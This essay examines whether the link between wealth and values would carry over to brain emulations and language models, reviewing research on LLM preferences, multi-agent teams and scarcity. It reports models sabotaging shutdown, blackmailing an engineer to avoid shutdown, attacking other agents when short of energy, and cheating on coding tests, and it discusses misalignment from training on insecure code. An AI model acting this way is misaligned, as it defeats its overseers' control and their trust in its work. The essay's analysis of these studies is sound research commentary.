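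Researchers would have a strong incentive to keep looking for useful edits to ems. A reader replied to Hanson that any firm would switch to an edited em that did the same work with 10% less processing power, and that the researchers who made the edit could collect a 5% licence fee from a whole industry. Another reader suggested on Econlib that owners would keep an em's intellect and remove its self-awareness. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain for self-awareness that could be removed without stopping the rest from working.

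That answer is good for the first years of an em economy, since the appeal of emulation is that it doesn't require anyone to understand the brain. It gets weaker over time because trial and error doesn't require understanding either, and an em era of a thousand subjective years leaves plenty of time for trials. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson noted that Caplan and Alexander both fear that competition will turn workers into something inhuman. I expect they are too pessimistic about the early ems and closer to the truth about later ones.

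### Shulman's superorganisms

Competition might also favour ems who care less about themselves than any human does. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, predicted that groups of related copies would emerge, with members willing to die for the group's aims. He called these groups superorganisms, a term biologists use for ant colonies.

The simplest advantage of such a group is that it can avoid fatigue. An employer saves an em's state when she is working at her best. For each short job, he starts a copy from that state and deletes it when the job is done. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. At subsistence wages, even a modest advantage could drive out everybody else. Suppose an ordinary em can pay at most $1.25 for an hour of hardware, and a member of a superorganism produces enough to pay $3.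 The superorganism will keep adding members until the price of hardware rises past $1.25, and the ordinary em can then no longer pay for the hardware she runs on.

Some members might accept deletion because they believe that what matters in survival is that somebody continues with their memories and character. Shulman cites a survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third leaned toward saying the person survives, and slightly fewer toward saying the person dies. Other members might feel like soldiers who can give their lives for their country because comrades will take over their projects.

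A superorganism would keep its members loyal by testing copies in staged situations and saving a version that passed. It would then replace each working copy with a fresh one before experience could change the copy's values. If employers did this widely, it would undermine Hanson's forecast about farmer values, because poverty can't gradually make an em more religious or dutiful if she is reset to the same saved state every evening. Hanson's spurs wouldn't have time to change either, since they end within hours, but the longer-lived ems who make them would.

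Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, doubted that the benefits of shared values would outweigh the drawbacks on a large scale. Teams and firms have always been more united than nations, and even agents with perfectly matched values can coordinate poorly. A group that keeps resetting its members to one version also loses what they learn in different jobs, so the best all-round version may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Contracts and property rights could provide most of the same gains. For example, an em could agree before copying that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer afford to keep running. Hanson accepted that copies who had trained together would coordinate somewhat more easily, but he saw no reason for that to unite a whole civilisation.

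Shulman's proposals for improving workers would take ems furthest from their human originals. A superorganism could educate thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them all, use the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could do the same with changes to the emulation software. This closely resembles the reinforcement learning that developers use on language models, except that it starts from a brain rather than a network trained to predict text. After enough rounds, an em's character would depend largely on which traits scored well in the tests.

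An evolved response to wealth would survive such training only if it improved the scores or made no difference to them. Worry about money might survive, since a worried em may work harder. A taste for leisure that grows with income would be an obvious trait to remove. Hanson expects traits that support social life, and those humans share with most mammals, to last longest because they are the most deeply entrenched. But an employer who can't remove a trait can still choose copies in whom it is weak. Each round of selection or editing therefore makes ems more like trained models and makes studies of ordinary people a poorer guide to them.

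### Workers without kin or rank

In *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a talk at Oxford, Shulman (2010) extended the superorganism argument to any intelligent software that people could copy easily. Language models fit that description, and each running copy, called an instance, already works much as a spur would. When its task ends, what it learned is lost unless it left notes or the developer uses the record for later training. Every new instance starts from the same weights, so resetting it takes no special procedure.

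Nobody asks an instance for its consent either. An em would need some belief about survival that made ending acceptable, but an instance of a language model can end without one. Training may still make a model resist being stopped before it finishes a task. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, found that several models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when instructed not to interfere with it. This may well come from training that rewards finished work rather than from anything like a fear of death. If so, it wouldn't give an instance a reason to object to ending once the work was done.

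Instances of a model also share a reputation, as members of a clan would, because customers who catch one in a serious mistake will distrust the rest. The developer has to deal with the consequences, so the instances don't need to feel loyal to each other. Companies can sell faster service at a higher price, but a fast instance doesn't outrank a slow one unless somebody sets the system up that way.

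Recent work with teams of AI agents gives some idea of what such workers need instead of kinship and rank. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how sixteen copies of one model wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into machine instructions. A copy claimed a task by creating a file that the others could see. This worked well while there were many separate faults to fix. But when the copies tried to compile Linux, a huge operating system, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini then used an established compiler for most of the Linux files, changing the selection each time, so that the copies could work on different bugs.

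The copies had the same weights and the same goal, so conflicting loyalties can't explain why they interfered with each other. They did so largely because they were so alike. This supports what Hanson told Shulman about shared values, at least for a small team.

Poor communication causes similar trouble. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that splits up a question and sends helpers to research the parts. When it gave them vague instructions, several helpers did the same searches. The engineers taught it to give each helper a clear objective, a format for the answer and limits on the task. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) identifies fourteen kinds of failure across several such systems. Agents failed to ask for clarification, withheld information that others needed, or ignored what other agents told them.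 A human team that gets on well can have all these problems too, but its members usually notice when a colleague seems confused.

According to *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), the software company Cursor first gave all its agents equal status and let them claim tasks through a shared file. Agents held on to their claims for too long, and twenty of them got about as much done as two or three. They also made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard parts. Cursor then made some agents planners, who created tasks, and others workers, who did the tasks without coordinating with other workers. Another agent judged at the end of each cycle whether to continue. With this arrangement, hundreds of agents could work on one project for weeks.

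So rank can be useful to agents that have no evolved feeling for it. Human managers depend partly on respect, ambition and fear of dismissal to get people to follow orders. Cursor's planners had authority because the engineers wrote it into the agents' instructions, and the engineers could have reversed the ranks by editing them.

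## Models trained on human text and human choices

Language models have no evolved feeling for rank, but their training text is full of people who have one. It includes people seeking promotion, explaining their bankruptcies to family, and arguing about who deserves what. If trained models inherit the human link between wealth and values at all, they probably learn it from this text as part of human culture. But knowledge of how people respond to poverty is different from a tendency to respond the same way, and most experiments so far have tested for the knowledge.

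### What prediction passes on

Suppose a letter in the training text begins with a shopkeeper telling her sister that she has lost her savings. The next few sentences are more likely to mention prayer, shame or a loan than a holiday in Greece. A base model would predict them badly if it ignored the lost savings, so it learns to use that information. After millions of such passages, the model has in effect estimated *P*(*v* | *w*), the probability that a writer expresses a value *v* given the wealth *w* that the text implies. If 30% of poor diarists in the training text mention prayer and 15% of rich ones do, the diaries the model generates for poor writers will mention prayer about twice as often as those it generates for rich writers.

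A base model can reproduce the link between wealth and values whenever it writes as a person, but only as accurately as its training text records it. Most people in Hanson's farming era couldn't write, so much of what a model learns about their piety and obedience comes from better-off people, such as priests, landlords and tax collectors.

The estimate also describes only the narrator, so the model doesn't learn directly from it what to do when its own budget runs low.

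### Portraying a response and having one

A model can portray a response to poverty without having one, just as an actor who plays a miser may tip generously offstage. The model portrays the response when it writes or chooses as a poor character would. It has the response if a change in its own circumstances, such as the budget it can spend on a job, regularly changes its later choices. This definition concerns behaviour, so it applies whether or not the model feels anything.

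If the response to scarcity belongs to the model, it should appear even when nobody has given the model a character to play. It should also survive a change of wording, since an agent with $3 left is equally short of money whether the prompt calls it poor or just lists the balance. And it should sometimes interfere with the model's task. Acting poor doesn't interfere when the task is to write as a poor man. But if a model told to produce an accurate report skips paid fact-checks to save money it has no other use for, it is doing more than playing a character.

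Humans don't pass these tests perfectly either. Their survey answers change with the wording, and a rich man who gives to charity when his friends are watching may be playing a part too. An em would do about as well as the person it came from, so the fair standard is how consistent people usually are.

### Rich and poor characters in the prompt

The economist John Horton started much of this work in 2023 with *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. He put classic economics questions to GPT-3, an early language model, and gave it characters to answer as. In one, the model had to judge whether it was fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a snowstorm. Its answers changed with the size of the increase and the politics Horton had assigned to it. In a game about dividing money, a sentence telling the model to care only about fairness, or only about its own payoff,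 changed its choices. This is convenient for simulating people but makes it hard to find out what the model itself values.

Dubedy (2026) varied wealth directly in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*. GPT-4.1 played slot machines as a rich character with $10,000, a middle one with $500 or a poor one with $50. It could bet or walk away in each of up to 50 rounds. A win paid double, and the chance of winning was 50% on one machine, 35% on another, and rose after each loss on a third. Each character played 150 sessions. The rich one lasted an average of 1.1 rounds, the middle one 7.8 and the poor one 37.4. At least half of the poor character's sessions lasted all 50 rounds.

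The differences are very large, but the prompts may well have caused them. They told the rich character to preserve its wealth and avoid unnecessary risk, and the poor one to take calculated risks to improve its situation. Dubedy answers, correctly, that the instructions didn't specify how long to play, but a fair test would give all three characters the same goal and change only the balance. The model's reported feelings don't help explain its choices either. On the machine with the worst odds, the poor character reported feeling cautious 302 times while labelling its strategy risk-seeking.

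A poor person may not gamble. Dubedy relies on prospect theory, which predicts that people take risks to get out of a loss, and a character with $50 might see its whole situation as a loss. In Hanson's account, however, poor farmers rely on rules and neighbours because a single bad year could kill them. The training text includes both risk-taking and cautious poor people, and the prompt helps determine which kind the model plays.

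There is less evidence on rank. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) used language models to simulate people playing the trust game, in which one player chooses how much money to send to another, the sum grows, and the second player chooses how much to send back. With both models tested, simulated people sent more if they placed themselves in a higher social class. Studies of real people conflict. Piff and colleagues (2010) found that lower-class people trusted others more, while Korndörfer and colleagues (2015) found the opposite in larger samples. The models may have reproduced whichever pattern is more common in writing, and since they learned from much the same text, they could easily agree on a stereotype.

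Two models can also behave in opposite ways when playing the same character. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested two small models from the same family on choices between money now and more money later. When answering as a heroin user, the smaller model became more impulsive, but the larger one became less impulsive when it reasoned step by step, apparently because it drew on stories of recovery.

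Models can pick up a preference from a report of what other people like, even without a character. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen, a Chinese model, about two imaginary currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. Half of the copies read that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, and the other half read the reverse. Each copy then chose between a sure payment in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. The models were much more likely to choose the sure payment when it came in the currency that people supposedly preferred. This effect weakened when following the preference meant giving up more money, most clearly when the sure payment was only 5, half the value of the lottery.

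Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models abstracts of papers on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. One paper estimated that people weigh a loss almost twice as heavily as a gain, and another found almost no difference. The models showed more loss aversion in their own choices when the abstract reported more of it in humans. However, the prompt told them to answer using only the information in the abstract, which weakens this evidence.

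Even so, the result makes Hanson's theory harder to test on language models. A model that gives more religious answers when its balance falls may just be repeating a pattern described in Inglehart's books or Hanson's blog.

### Scarcity without a character

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents in a simulated grid world where they could gather, share or steal energy and died when they ran out. The prompts described the world and the possible actions but did not tell the agents to stay alive. In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Standing still used one unit per turn. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, and two Gemini models did so in half. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials, and GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared.

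When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o attacked in only 16.7% of trials. All the percentages are multiples of a sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition, so attacks may have dropped from five to one. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. If the change is real, GPT-4o fails the test of wording, because an agent about to run out of energy is in the same position whether or not the prompt calls the situation a game. The word "game" may have changed what kind of story the model was continuing.

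In another test, agents were told to fetch a treasure, and some had to cross lethal poison to reach it. GPT-4o always obeyed when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it was poisoned, so its response to the danger seems to interfere with its task. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time on either path. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on text gives models in general a habit of trying to survive. But all eight models learned from human text, so if text were enough to produce that habit, one would expect all eight to show it. How developers train the models afterwards probably matters at least as much.

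*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) compared messages between trading agents according to how much stock the sender had left. Agents in the lowest quarter had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned message (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 2.29). When other language models judged the messages, the ratio fell to between 1.31 and 1.36, and the confidence intervals included 1, meaning no effect. An agent short of stock may mislead others to get more, which would make sense for any trader. Or it may be too busy to check its facts, much as the psychologists' volunteers with few shots left focused on the next round. The data are consistent with both explanations.

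Handing out money at random, as lotteries do, is a cleaner way to test the effect of wealth. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, had 100 agents live in a simulated lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, where they worked shifts, ran businesses and bought food. After one simulated day, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each. Almost two weeks later, they still had 96.7% of it. They had spent about 200 rupees more than the other agents, a difference that could be due to chance. Human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall, though those estimates usually cover months rather than two weeks.

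Getting richer hardly affected what these agents did. Swedish lottery winners didn't change their moral values either, but unlike the agents, they probably didn't leave nearly all the money in the bank. Regmi and colleagues did not measure the agents' values, and most of their runs used one mid-sized open model. When they replaced it with another, every outcome they measured changed, so the best commercial models might well behave differently. Deleting the agents' memories had no detectable effect.

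### Do models have preferences of their own?

Wealth can only change a model's values if the model has some. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for them by making 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then assumed that the value of an outcome *x* varies around an average *μ*(*x*) with variance *σ*²(*x*), which gives the probability of choosing *x* over *y*:

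*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)] / √[*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)] )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 apart and the variances add up to 1, the model picks the better outcome 84% of the time.

This formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The largest models had circular preferences (*x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*) in fewer than 1% of sets of three options. Some of the preferences were ugly. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also had more similar preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this comes from overlapping training text.

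The main criticism concerns the forced choice. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with a scale that included a neutral answer, and GPT-4o valued lives equally. Without that answer, the ranking came back. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depends. Such answers made up between 48% and 100% of responses about stated preferences, depending on the model. A forced choice may therefore exaggerate a trivial leaning into a ranking of countries. It could also expose a real leaning that the model has learned to mask with a neutral answer. To find out which, researchers have to attach consequences to the choice.

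Risk preferences have similar weaknesses. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and these scores set the odds of its answers. If *u*(A) and *u*(B) are the scores for answering A and B, the odds of A over B are e^([*u*(A) − *u*(B)]/*τ*), where *τ* is the temperature setting. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 2 between the scores gives odds of about 7 to 1. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) treats this gap as a measure of how strongly the model prefers A.

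Buchanan and Foster offered twelve models choices between investments with different returns and risks. All twelve were risk-averse, and they ranked the investments fairly consistently. But moving an option to another place on the menu, or adding a third option that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred it. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have whatever attitude to risk they chose, and its choices closely matched their targets. A developer could presumably train a model to grow more cautious as its budget shrinks. The model would then have a real response to scarcity, but the response would come from the developer.

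Models' preferences predict their behavior least well when they should affect the quality of the models' work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first ranked the preferences of seven models using Mazeika and colleagues' method. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of new choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund something the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which promise the model had been given.

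Entries that competed for a favourite cause won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better: entries written with an added instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons against entries from the same prompt without it, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced entries that won 61.2%. A conscientious human translator might also do equally good work whatever the sponsor funded, so the result doesn't prove that the rankings are meaningless. But it suggests that a model can rank outcomes very consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks highly.

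Money has much the same effect. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) promised five older models $1,000 for completing a task. The models couldn't have spent the money, but they reported more motivation and chose the paid task more often. They didn't reliably do it better, though telling them that a task was meaningless did make their work worse. People also say they are keener when there is a prize, so the models' reports and choices are what one would expect from training on human text.

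The best evidence that models have preferences of their own comes from *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 models chose between tasks and then had to perform the ones they picked. In one experiment, each model could complete a set number of items or twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Although nobody had asked the models to act bored, they tended to choose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, even when the output length was the same. This tendency was stronger in more capable models.

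The models also strongly preferred what Wang and colleagues call leisure. To find leisure questions, the researchers let models write freely and then worked out which questions would produce similar answers. A model that picks such a question may enjoy the subject in some sense, or it may just be more likely to produce the kind of text it usually writes. The aversion to tedium is harder to explain this way, because developers often reward models for doing tedious work. But neither preference depends on how rich or poor the model is.

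None of these experiments both makes a model poorer in the way an em could become poorer and then checks its values, using several wordings and situations where acting on those values would make its work worse. The evidence so far suggests that models have a few stable preferences of their own, but that their responses to wealth are mostly portrayals.

### Training on choices, lives and brains

People leave a lot out when they write about their decisions, and some of what they write is wrong. A model trained on the decisions themselves might inherit more. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, called Centaur. It is a version of Llama, Meta's open language model, trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. The further training counted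 only errors in predicting people's choices, not errors in predicting the experiments' instructions.

Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on people whose data it had never seen. Centaur gave their actual choices a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training. It also beat psychologists' specialised models in all but one experiment. The extra training made its internal activity better at predicting brain scans, although it included no scans.

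Predicting somebody's next choice is easier than behaving like them. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain this with a game that has two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds they swap. A program that usually repeats the player's last choice predicts most of the player's choices correctly. When it plays by itself, it keeps choosing the first machine long after the swap.

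Centaur had some of the same trouble. It predicted a simulated learner's choices well, but when it played alone it responded only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. Llama predicted the choices less well but played more like the learner. On another two-machine task, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur explored about as much as people do, but Namazova and colleagues found that its play differed substantially from people's. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues more broadly that predicting people's choices doesn't explain how they think.

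*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) discusses a related suspicion, that Centaur could perform well from a person's earlier choices alone, while ignoring the instructions. It notes that two earlier studies had tested this on only four experiments each. If the suspicion is right, it matters for the link between wealth and values, because a model that ignores a sentence saying that the player has just lost everything can't respond to the loss.

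Even a perfect Centaur would learn only some of the human traits that text leaves out. It would pick up habits that people seldom mention, such as trying new options more often when many rounds remain. But volunteers in psychology experiments usually play for small sums, in sessions too short for their lives to change. To give a model the link between wealth and values, it would be better to train it on records that follow the same people as their finances change, such as the British survey that tracked lottery wins and party support, or Chen's data on Indonesian households before and after the crash.

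*Cross-Centaur* (2026) gets closer to copying an individual. It shows a model what a person did in one task and trains it to predict what the same person did in another. In tests with four small language models, this worked better than ordinary Centaur training on people who weren't in the training data. To predict across tasks, a model has to learn something about the person that carries over from one task to the other, perhaps patience or caution.

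A model could learn far more from thirty years of one woman's emails, purchases and diaries. It might then inherit the way she behaved after each promotion and each lost job, which other people's writing would not reveal. But if she was never poor, any prediction of how she would respond to poverty would be a guess.

Brain recordings might fill some of these gaps. The roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety* includes proposals to train AI systems on brain data and to infer the brain's objectives from it. Recordings could capture reactions that people neither describe nor act on, such as a moment of dread on opening a bill. But a network could predict that dread without the prediction affecting its choices. Developers would have to connect the two, and they would need recordings of the same people in good times and bad. An em's reactions already affect its choices, because the emulation copies those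 connections from the brain.

### Statistical association or cultural inheritance?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models only complete patterns. They describe a model's vocabulary as a map with paths from each token to those that may follow. The model writes an answer by taking a random walk along these paths, and its training and the prompt determine the odds of each step. It uses statistical inference even where human judgement involves emotions, motives and goals. Making the model larger improves its estimates of the odds but doesn't give it a motive.

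This is a fair description of how a base model works, but it doesn't settle whether a model can respond to scarcity. The odds at each step depend on all the text so far, which can include a falling bank balance. If a low balance regularly made a model refuse risky jobs, whatever the wording and even when its task suffered, an economist could study that response much as she studies a person's. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a stronger point when they warn against inferring inner similarity from similar output, and the experiments with rich and poor characters support that warning.

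Hanson sees much more continuity between people and AI. In the post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* on Overcoming Bias, he counts as a person's descendant anything that the person caused to resemble them and that can produce further similar things. A novel can be a descendant of its author, especially if it leads others to write similar novels. Hanson considers AIs unusually worthy descendants of humanity because they are "inheriting pretty much everything about our culture that they are capable of inheriting". They lack human DNA, but he regards DNA as a temporary way of storing behaviour.

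A reader objected that AIs don't think as we do, since their brains and bodies work differently. Hanson's claim allows for this, because it covers only what AIs are capable of inheriting. How much that is depends on which part of human values one has in mind. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, suggest dividing human values into a mammalian, a cognitive and a cultural part. They wanted to give AI systems a head start in learning human values, but the division also helps to show what text can carry:

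| Part of human values | Examples | How well text covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Mammalian | Fear, rage, grief, play, lust, care for the young | Writers describe these at length, but a description of hunger doesn't make the reader hungry |
| Cognitive | Working out what one wants and what it would cost | Fairly well, because people often write down their reasoning |
| Cultural | Religions, laws, manners, ideas of fairness | Best, because people already pass on much of this in words |

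In a second version, Sarma and colleagues add what humans have built on mammalian feelings, such as family membership, group loyalty, storytelling and gifts. Text covers the customs involved much better than the feelings. For example, a model can learn what a guest should bring to a wedding in Kerala without acquiring any desire to be included.

In Hanson's account, farmer values depend on both cultural norms and a mammalian fear that enforces them. Training on text passes on the norms well but is much less certain to pass on the fear. However, by Hanson's rule of thumb about genes and culture, whatever varies with the economy is probably mostly cultural, and text covers culture best. This is a stronger argument that models would inherit the link between wealth and values than any of the experiments provide.

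But people usually adopt something close to one culture, even though they hear about many. Parents praise and shame a child, other children leave her out, and she imitates whoever she admires. A base model learns thousands of cultures at once, from texts as different as Puritan sermons and hippies' memoirs, and can write from the perspective of any of them. Assistant training then determines which values it expresses by default.

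So a model may inherit values that wealth helped shape in people, without its own values depending on wealth. People in rich countries wrote a large share of its training text, so it is much like a poor shepherd who adopts the values of his richer neighbours. Mazeika and colleagues found that most models have similar political preferences, which lean left by American standards, though assistant training may have caused some of that.

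If models learn their values mostly from human text and choices, thousands of copies working for the bare cost of their chips would keep the attitudes of comfortable people. Hanson expects poor ems to lose those attitudes. The models' values could still follow the economy indirectly, since later models will learn from what people write later. A long depression might make new models more pious or more obedient, but only after it had changed the people who wrote the text.

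## Assistants with a designed character and agents that handle money

A developer can write down the character it wants assistant training to produce. Anthropic, for example, has written a long document, called a constitution, about how its Claude models should act and why. Claude's attitude to money comes partly from this document, which stays the same whether an hour of Claude's work sells for $60 or five cents, whereas an em's attitude would come from her original's life and her own experiences afterwards.

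### How a written character gets into the weights

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that the finished assistant is still best understood as a character, like those in a base model's stories. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same promotion, a base model has to keep track of what each wants and knows. Assistant training uses this ability to produce one more character, the Assistant, and adjusts its traits.

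Marks and colleagues cite researchers who found a pattern of activity inside the networks that is associated with assistant-like characters. The pattern exists before assistant training, when it fits helpful, professional humans. Human traits also appear by accident, as when a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic has written that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

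If this is right, assistant training modifies a character something like a conscientious office worker, without erasing what the base model learned about people. Such a worker with $12 in the bank would react in fairly predictable ways, and the assistant may react the same way unless its developers change those reactions too.

Editing one trait can also change others. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who adds security holes without being asked is probably malicious, so the training made a malicious character more likely. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data asked for insecure code. Similarly, a developer who rewards an agent for pressing its suppliers for better terms might unintentionally give it other traits of a hard-pressed trader, including the fear of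 ruin.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe one way Anthropic uses its constitution in training. Given a section of the constitution, a model writes a difficult problem for an imagined user, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work. It drafts an answer, rereads the section and rewrites the answer to fit it better. Developers then train on the rewritten answers.

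In other experiments, the researchers trained models on about 12,000 invented stories in which characters set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in hard conversations. The stories described the characters' inner reactions as well as their actions, because the researchers wanted the assistant to learn both. Developers could presumably write similar stories about characters who stay calm when their bank account is empty. To get the same calm from a brain emulation, an employer would have to pick a calm person to emulate or edit the emulated brain.

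### Where a model's wealth would have to appear

After releasing a model, developers usually leave its weights alone until they replace it with a new version. Let *θ* stand for the weights, *x* for the text in front of the model and *a* for a possible next action. The model takes that action with probability

*P*(*a* | *x*, *θ*)

An agent's bank balance isn't in this formula unless *x* mentions it. If thieves empty the account and no message reports the theft, the agent behaves exactly as before. An em who hadn't checked her bank statement would do the same, but once she hears the news, the connections in her brain change as she learns. A bad year therefore leaves her a somewhat different person, even when she is thinking about something else. The agent's *θ* doesn't change, so a bad year stops affecting its behavior once the text describing that year is gone.

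Economic conditions can therefore affect a model's behaviour only through the text it is reading, saved notes that are added to that text, or retraining.

Saved notes are a poor substitute for memory. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, or about 22,000 words, and could store anything else in a database. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day, with the sales, the stock and whether the day had been good or bad, but it never looked one up, whereas an em would remember her bad days without having to decide to.

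Retraining changes the weights *θ* for every copy of the model at once. A copy with $5 and a copy with $50,000 get the same new weights, so retraining can't make their characters drift apart. Two copies of an em with different fortunes, however, could grow apart over the years, as Hanson's theory requires.

Developers could instead keep training each agent on its own experience, or give it a non-text signal of its balance. The agent would then have a state that changed with its wealth, although its developers would still decide what effect that state had.

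### How firmly does the character hold?

In 2025 Anthropic put AI models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 did this and concluded that its training had a gap. Nearly all its examples of good behaviour were ordinary chats, but in the test the model acted on its own with access to email. They think that when such training gives too little guidance, a model falls back on expectations it formed from earlier training text, which includes science fiction about AIs. The model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

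The researchers then tried to reduce this misbehavior through training. Claude Sonnet 4 initially misbehaved in 22% of a set of such tests. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the transcripts also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

The researchers' most efficient method was to train the model on conversations in which it advised people about their own dilemmas. These conversations hardly resembled the test, but they cut misbehaviour to about 1% with a tenth as much text as the first attempt, and the model also did better in a broader audit. When the researchers didn't rewrite the answers to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%. So the quality of the examples mattered far more than their number or their likeness to the test.

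This is encouraging for designing a character, but Anthropic was testing its own models on invented dilemmas. The models also don't present all of the designed character as their own. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when researchers asked for its own view than when they asked what Claude thinks.

Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, from the Anthropic team that studies the insides of models, he says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had found much the same about their weaker methods, but Lindsey wrote seven months later, so the better methods evidently haven't solved the problem.

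For the link between wealth and values, the worrying cases are those where an assistant has money of its own. Assistants have answered many questions about other people's budgets, but they have much less experience of holding an account, owing a debt or going bankrupt, and their training probably covers these situations thinly. If a model then falls back on its earlier training text, it will do what the people in that text did, such as hoard, borrow, plead or cheat. An assistant that is generous and calm in every chat could therefore act as a frightened person would when it first goes bankrupt.

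Weak generalisation makes an assistant's designed character less reliable, but the assistant won't necessarily respond to poverty as a human would. It could also behave like one of the many fictional AIs in its training text, which seldom worry about money.

### Desperation over a shrinking budget

The best evidence that something human does come back comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories in which characters felt each of 171 emotions. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity for each emotion. In one check, a user told the model how much Tylenol, a painkiller, they had taken, and the researchers changed only the dose. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger and the pattern for "calm" weakened.

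The pattern for "desperate" became active late in a coding session, when the model detected that it was quickly using up its token budget, the amount of text it could use on the job. Tokens are about the nearest thing to money that such a model has. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, the model then reasoned that it needed to be efficient and carried on with the remaining tasks. Both a sensible person and a good planner with no emotions would do the same, so the economising alone is little evidence of emotion.

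The same pattern can have worse effects. When the researchers artificially strengthened it, the model cheated more on programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly. An early version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of a set of tests, and strengthening the pattern raised that rate. In some cases the model cheated more while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. An agent's calm account of its finances is therefore weak evidence that no such pattern is affecting its behavior.

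These results are harder to explain as role-play than those from the experiments with rich and poor characters, because nobody had told the model to act poor. Anthropic also found that the patterns come from the early training on text, and that assistant training changes when they become active. In Sonnet 4.5, that training made the "broody" and "gloomy" patterns more active and the "exasperated" pattern less active. So a human reaction can remain in an altered form after assistant training and still affect what the model does.

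A low budget activated the pattern in one example, and strengthening the pattern by hand caused cheating in other tasks, but nobody has connected the two findings. A further experiment would be needed to show that a low budget makes a model cheat by activating the pattern. The researchers' method for the Tylenol question would suit it well, with a bank balance in place of the dose.

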